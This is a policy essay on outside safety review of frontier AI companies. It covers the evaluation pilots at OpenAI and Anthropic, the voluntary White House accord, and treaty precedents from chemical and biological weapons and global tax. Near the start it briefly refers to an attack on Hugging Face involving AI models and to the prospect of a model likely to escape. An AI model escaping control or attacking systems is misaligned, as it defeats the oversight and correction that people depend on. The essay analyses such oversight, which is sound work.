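Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has some protection against being used to make OpenAI look good, since it is taking no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will also receive the complete findings.

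The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit. One of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, according to CBS News. If Transluce found signs that a similar model was likely to escape, it could tell the board committee but could not publish the finding.

Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo called its right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

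Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI linked them to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise from September. OpenAI could still keep that promise, since it and Transluce intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

None of these published terms gives an evaluator the power to stop a release. METR can't block Anthropic's decisions, although its findings aren't subject to Anthropic's veto. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions. Evaluators can embarrass a company or persuade its staff, but the company has no legal duty to act on their findings.

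### The accord and the abandoned pledge

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump on 29 September. They wrote that they "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits, including work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised its "tremendous self-policing aspect".

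In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies writes that a government lawyer would replace the accord's "believe" and "should" with "will" or "shall". Nobody can show that a company has broken a promise about what it believes. The accord uses "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly and establish standards, so their firmest commitments are to hold meetings and help write the rules that would apply to them.

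The accord may still have had some effect. OpenAI said its pilots supported its commitments under the accord, which gave journalists something to check. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI had admitted political pressure had forced it to act, but the statement the article quotes contains no such admission.

Companies can also withdraw their own promises. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it removed the promise from its safety policy and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that such a promise made little sense for one company while its rivals pressed ahead.

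Under the new policy, Anthropic might still pause when it is far ahead, since it would then be less likely to lose its lead by delaying. It would continue in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. A binding rule that covered every leading developer would deal with Kaplan's objection, but no company can create one by itself.

### Why a company would accept review

A company may let in outside evaluators because it fears its own models. METR's trial in February supports this explanation a little, because four companies gave METR access months before the attack on Hugging Face. But if a frightened company expects less careful rivals to build the same technology anyway, it may carry on and invite evaluators to help it avoid the worst mistakes. Anthropic gave METR access and dropped its pledge to pause in the same month, and both decisions fit this reasoning.

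A company may instead want review mainly to bind its competitors. Kaplan's argument suggests this motive, as do the requests for common standards at the Security Council and OpenAI's complaint that California had singled it out. But companies have also opposed rules that applied equally to their rivals. OpenAI fought SB 1047, which would have covered all the leading American developers, and Meta rejected a European code based on a law that applies to everyone selling there. They may have disliked those particular rules, but a company that wants equal treatment should eventually be able to name a binding rule it would accept.

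Critics sometimes suspect that large AI companies want regulation because it would keep out newcomers. This is economically plausible, since a $20 million review of one model would take 0.2 percent of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue and 20 percent at one with $100 million. But the strictest rules so far mostly exempt small developers, and a company that invites METR into its own offices imposes no costs on anyone else. The critics' case would be stronger if the leading companies asked governments to require equally expensive reviews of every developer.

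Concern for reputation best explains the timing of the companies' offers in the autumn. The promises of employee-like access came about two months after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's terms had become narrower by November. Voluntary review may also help companies argue that governments don't need to impose anything stricter. But concern for reputation can also make a company give up real control. Anthropic agreed to publication terms without a veto within days of Reuters' report that it had sought more control. A person familiar with the talks said that the company had recently become more open.

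A company can have several of these motives at once, and its executives may disagree. Public statements don't show which motives it has, because a company with any of the four would say it cares about safety. Decisions that require the company to give something up would be more informative.

| What a company might do | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Let an outside evaluator delay one of its models while rivals release theirs | Fear of its own models |
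| Lobby for a strict law that covers all leading developers, even if the law would delay its own next model | A wish to bind rivals equally |
| Oppose exemptions or free testing for small developers whose models pose little risk | Protection from newcomers |
| Narrow evaluators' access once public attention fades | Reputation |

The first chance to observe some of this should come around mid-January 2027, when Transluce's six weeks end. Apollo's pilot will take longer. If OpenAI then allows the broader assessment it has discussed, even after an unflattering report, concern for its reputation will be a less convincing explanation. A narrower second round would support that explanation.

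## How blocking by states differs from blocking by companies

States take on treaty duties by consenting to them, while companies have to obey the law wherever they operate. If OpenAI narrows its evaluators' access in 2027, for example, Congress can pass a law to widen it again, but no foreign legislature can override a US refusal to join a treaty. A company can stop a treaty only by getting a government to refuse or weaken it.

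| | A state | A company |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standing | Can withhold consent to a treaty | Must obey the law where it operates |
| Means | Staying out, vetoes, exemptions, leaving | Lobbying, lawsuits, limits on access, leaving a market |
| Visibility | Votes and withdrawals are public, but threats often aren't | Much of it happens in private |
| Motive | Security, power over rivals, sovereignty, protecting its own companies | Profit, trade secrets, reputation, staying ahead of competitors |
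| Who can override the refusal | Its own voters or legislature, but rarely anyone abroad | Governments and courts |
| Ease of reversal | A new government can change course, but a treaty may need two-thirds of the Senate | The company can change its mind in a day, or a law can force it to |

The main exception for states is the UN Security Council, which can bind a country that objects, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

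Two weapons treaties help show how much a company's stance matters when a government decides. One brought international inspectors into private chemical plants, and the other would have brought them into drug and biotechnology plants.

### Chemical companies that wanted the treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, bans chemical weapons. Ordinary factories can make many of the ingredients, so international inspectors regularly visit private plants. A member that suspects cheating can also demand a short-notice *challenge inspection* of any site in another member country.

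The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its main trade association, whose members had more than 90 percent of the country's capacity for basic chemicals, helped write the rules on inspections and trade secrets, according to a White House fact sheet that the Federation of American Scientists posted as *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. The association's president said senators acted surprised whenever he came to lobby for the treaty (Remillard 1997, *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*).

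The industry had commercial reasons to support the treaty. The fact sheet estimated that the treaty would affect about 2,000 American companies. Of these, 1,800 would only have to tick a box about how much they produced, and about 140 were likely to face routine inspections. If the United States stayed out, the treaty's trade restrictions on non-members would put $600 million of American sales at risk each year. The White House was campaigning for the treaty, so these figures may favour it. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opposed ratification, suggested that the industry hoped to sell more chemicals to countries such as Iran. On either account, companies expected to earn more with the treaty than without it.

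The Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions, according to a statement by President Bill Clinton (Acronym Institute, 1997). One condition barred inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to foreign laboratories. Clinton's negotiators had also agreed that inspectors would need a warrant to search a business that refused them entry (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1997).

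Congress went further in October 1998. The law that put the treaty into effect lets the president refuse an inspection of "any facility in the United States" if the inspection may threaten national security, according to the U.S. Code's *National security exception* (2019). A Senate committee had added this power to the bill. Supporters of the treaty hoped to remove it later, but Congress passed the whole bill as part of a large spending law (Congressional Research Service, 2002).

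The arms-control researcher Amy Smithson wrote in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the chemical industry, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had all accepted the treaty's inspection rules. The objections came from members of Congress, who said they were protecting security and business secrets. A Massachusetts senator complained in the Congressional Record of "nonindustry people shouting industry concern". So Congress limited inspections partly on behalf of chemical companies, even though the companies' own association had not asked it to.

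The industry's support may have been necessary for ratification. With all 100 senators voting, the treaty needed 67 votes and would have failed if eight supporters had switched sides. A hostile chemical industry could plausibly have persuaded that many. But the industry's support did not prevent the law from giving the president the power to refuse inspections.

That power has had little practical effect so far, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first quarter-century. Smithson also expected that inspectors would rarely need foreign laboratories, since they bring their own equipment. She worried more that other countries would copy the American exceptions. In the 2001 talks on biological weapons, Pakistan asked for a right to refuse investigations on national security grounds, though there is no evidence that it took the idea from the American law.

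The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* treats companies much more strictly than it treats the president. Any plant that handles the listed chemicals above certain amounts must report to the Commerce Department, according to *Testimony of The Honorable R. Roger Majak*. The act also provides for civil and criminal penalties and the loss of export privileges. A company can make inspectors get a warrant but can't lawfully turn them away once they have one, while the president can turn them away even from a plant whose owner would let them in.

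### Drug companies and the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add one. Under the protocol, governments would declare their most relevant facilities each year. A new agency could investigate suspected violations and would also visit declared facilities that were not under suspicion.

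The American drug industry accepted the declarations and the investigations but opposed the other visits, which it thought would endanger trade secrets and companies' reputations. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, August 2000) sets out this position. Industry representatives and arms-control scientists wrote the article together. The industry also wanted plant managers, not government officials, to decide what visitors could see, and the scientists supported this.

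Inspections posed a risk to biological facilities that most chemical plants did not face. According to a bill in Congress, a single strain of bacteria could represent a large part of a company's investment, and a visitor might be able to carry one away. A 1994 Russian visit to a Pfizer plant in Indiana, which the State Department handled badly, also made the industry more wary of foreign inspectors.

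Some of the industry's objections were practical. Companies said they could not guarantee how many fermenters (tanks for growing microbes) a plant would have on a given day, according to Seachrist, who covered the dispute for BioWorld. They also argued that scheduled visits were useless because a violator could flush its equipment with bleach beforehand. That may be true, but it also supports surprise visits, which companies would have liked even less.

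On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the biological weapons protocol. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the draft would not help catch violators and that no changes could fix it, according to USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). Only a limited number of recognisable plants make the ingredients for chemical weapons, but the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant biological facilities. Inspections would also put business secrets at risk. He added that the United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and therefore the most security information to lose.

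### Whether the drug companies decided the outcome

Shortly before the United States rejected the draft, Rosenberg argued in *Allergic Reaction* that officials had encouraged industry criticism and used it as "a shield for unstated government policy concerns". She pointed out that the draft was less intrusive than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States had already joined, partly because it required no routine inspections and let the host country control access. European drug companies, often part of the same multinationals as the American ones, had cooperated with their governments.

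Rosenberg had campaigned for the protocol, but Mahley's own testimony supports her. In September 2000 he told Congress that the effect on American facilities "should be manageable". The US government also wanted to protect its own work. According to the Arms Control Association, it cited both the drug industry and its own research on bioterrorism when it pressed for fewer mandatory declarations.

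The industry probably helped weaken the draft, which made it easier for the government to call the draft too weak. But a friendlier industry would probably not have changed the result, because the government had its own secrets to protect and said that no version of the text would work. In 2004, experts from the American drug industry helped CSIS, a Washington research institute, look for ways to monitor the ban without exposing trade secrets (CSIS 2004), but this did not revive the talks. The Obama administration declined to restart them in 2009, arguing that a binding protocol would not achieve "meaningful verification or greater security" (Tucker, *Seeking Biosecurity Without Verification*).

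The refusal therefore outlasted a change of president and party. The earlier change from Bill Clinton to George W. Bush may have mattered more. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated the Clinton administration's policy on biological weapons, said that administration would have "embraced" the protocol, according to the Arms Control Association. But Colin Powell, Bush's secretary of state, thought the Clinton administration would probably also have rejected it.

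American consent might not have been enough either. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argued that the talks would have failed anyway. He wrote that Russia wanted definitions that could have protected illegal work, and that China, Iran and others wanted looser export controls. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, were more optimistic because more than 50 of about 55 negotiating states had backed the chairman's text in some form. Both accounts could be right, since the talks required consensus and a handful of states could block them. Ward had been deputy head of the American delegation, so he had some reason to blame other states too, but the objections he describes were on the record before the United States withdrew its support.

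Comparing the two treaties suggests that an industry's support depends on the treaty's terms. The drug industry's association also supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though the convention covered many of its members' plants. Chemical companies stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out, while drug companies faced no similar penalty.

A model's weights, like a drug company's bacterial strains, are valuable and easy to copy, so Mahley's argument about secrets would be at least as strong against AI review as it was against the protocol. His main technical argument would be weaker, at least until developers can train dangerous models with much less computing power. For now, AI developers are easy to find, as chemical companies are, because only a few train the leading models and they need large data centres.

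### The tax exemption for American multinationals

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits in each country where they operate. If a company paid less and its home country did not collect the difference, other countries could. The Biden administration supported the agreement, but Congress never passed the law to carry it out.

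Suppose an American company earns $100 million through a subsidiary in a country that taxes it at 5 percent. Leaving deductions aside, the subsidiary pays $10 million less than the 15 percent minimum. Under the original rules, another country where the company did business could have collected the difference.

The Trump administration objected, and Congress considered a new tax on investors from countries that applied the rule to American companies. In June 2025 the G7, a group of large, rich economies, agreed to exempt American multinationals on the grounds that American law already taxed them heavily enough (Mayer Brown, 2026). The Treasury then asked Congress to drop the retaliatory tax. More than 145 countries accepted the exemption on 5 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax*.

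Since the start of 2026, the exemption has covered both rules that let one country tax a group's low-taxed profits in another, according to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026). American companies still have to file reports, and a country can still top up the tax on profits earned within its borders, as Grant Thornton notes. In the example, only the country that hosts the subsidiary could collect the $10 million.

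No company could have won this exemption by itself, because winning it required a government that could threaten retaliation. The American government also had its own reasons to seek the exemption, since the rules let foreign governments tax profits that Congress had chosen to tax lightly or not at all. Republican tax policy leaders in Congress praised the Treasury for the deal, according to Grant Thornton's *Taxwriters cheer OECD Pillar 2 deal but will watch implementation* (2026).

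The United States could ask for a similar arrangement in AI. Under it, other countries would accept American domestic testing as equivalent to international review, and the agency would review everyone else's models. An American administration might find this attractive because it could describe the result as cooperation.

*The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax* (Milin and Georges, 2026) favors the weakened tax over no tax. This is reasonable for a tax, which still raises money from the companies it covers. Exempting American developers from AI review would do more damage, because most of the leading models are American and the most capable models pose a disproportionate share of the danger.

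### Four combinations of state and company

A developer and the government with authority over it can each be willing or unwilling to accept outside review. The table shows what usually follows for each combination, with the closest AI case from 2026. In the European cases, the government is the EU, which has authority because the companies sell there.

| | Company willing | Company unwilling |
|---|---|---|
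| **Government willing** | Binding review is possible. Closest case: the EU and the developers that signed its whole code of practice | The government can compel the company, which may lobby or sue. Closest case: the EU and Meta, which refused to sign |
| **Government unwilling** | Voluntary review only. Closest case: Anthropic and OpenAI admit evaluators while Washington rejects global governance | No review beyond what the company chooses. Closest case: a body that could stop an American release |

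The Chemical Weapons Convention belongs in the top left, though Congress made the American government less willing than the industry. The biological weapons protocol is harder to place because the government was unwilling by 2001 and the companies accepted only parts of it.

Anthropic and OpenAI appear twice in the bottom row because they are willing to accept some kinds of review but have not accepted others. They have admitted evaluators, but the published terms give no evaluator the power to stop a release. If "willing" means accepting a binding decision from an international body, no leading American developer has shown that it belongs on the left.

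Even without its government, a willing company could go a little further than a voluntary pledge by signing a contract with foreign evaluators. It could promise to hold back any model that failed their tests and agree to pay a large penalty if it broke the promise. A court could enforce the contract. But the company could decline to renew it, and its government could forbid the evaluation with an order like the one Anthropic received in June.

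That order also shows that the American government can compel a leading developer when it wants to, since Anthropic obeyed despite its objections. But the order concerned foreign access, so it doesn't show that the government would want to require safety review.

The US government's position matters more than the companies' because the government could bind the companies against their will if it changed its mind. If only the companies changed their minds, the result would still be voluntary review or private contracts.

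Whether the US government changes its position may still depend on the companies. A formal treaty fails if 34 of 100 senators vote against it. The president could instead ask both houses to approve an agreement as an ordinary law, but that would usually need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Campaign money from the AI industry could make either route harder.

### If a government takes over AI development

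Some researchers expect the American government to become much more involved in AI companies, and it could eventually run the leading project itself. The state's refusal and the company's would then be the same, because there would be no separate developer that a regulator could fine or a court could order to admit inspectors.

Foreign governments would also lose much of their influence. The European Commission can threaten OpenAI with the loss of European sales, but a military project may have nothing to sell there. Employees who revealed problems could be prosecuted for leaking state secrets instead of being fired.

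The biological weapons case suggests that a government takeover of AI development would make refusal more likely, because the US government was protecting its own biodefence work as well as companies' secrets. The White House also expected challenge inspections under the chemical treaty to involve military sites more often than commercial ones, and Congress let the president refuse them on grounds of national security, not trade secrets. An exemption for military AI would leave commercial models open to review today, but it would cover all of a government project.

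One advantage of a government takeover is that a president who wanted to accept review under a treaty could offer the project to inspectors without first overcoming company lobbying or lawsuits, much as Truman could offer American bombs in 1946. The two governments could also inspect each other's projects on equal terms, which is difficult when one side's models belong to several private companies.

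That advantage depends on the president's intentions, which can change. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem. Officials may make a believable promise, but their successors may want something else, and the same officials may become more aggressive as they gain power. Private ownership gives some protection, because a government that wants to misuse a model may first have to persuade or compel the company that runs it. In a government project, the officials who made the promise would also control the model.

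### If a company becomes too important to discipline

A company could also become so important that its government would be afraid to enforce the law against it. Banks provide a precedent. In 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted to failures that had let drug cartels launder money through it, and paid $1.9 billion to avoid prosecution in the United States. The next year the American attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute. The difficulty wasn't permanent, since Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas both pleaded guilty to American criminal charges in 2014.

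Suppose reviewers find that a model already in wide use has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected loss is $5 billion, so a government weighing only financial costs would withdraw the model if doing so cost the country less than that. If hospitals, banks and the armed forces depended on the model and withdrawing it would cost $20 billion, the government would withdraw it only if the risk exceeded 4 percent. Even without lobbying, the company could raise this threshold by becoming harder to replace.

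A hold on a new model is easier to enforce than a recall of one already in use, because customers can keep using the old model during a hold. A government can also act more freely when customers can switch to another developer. Both are reasons to review models before release and while several companies are still close to the lead.

A dominant AI company would still be legally required to obey, but its government would have a strong interest in protecting it from both foreign and domestic reviewers. The government might ask for an exemption, as Washington did for American multinationals, or decline to enforce a finding. To other countries this would look like a state blocking review, even though the government was acting because of the company's importance.

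Anthropic obeyed the government's order in June 2026, so it had not reached that point. But its models were only days old, and few customers could have come to depend on them. Ordering a company to withdraw a model that the armed forces and large banks had used for two years would be a harder test.
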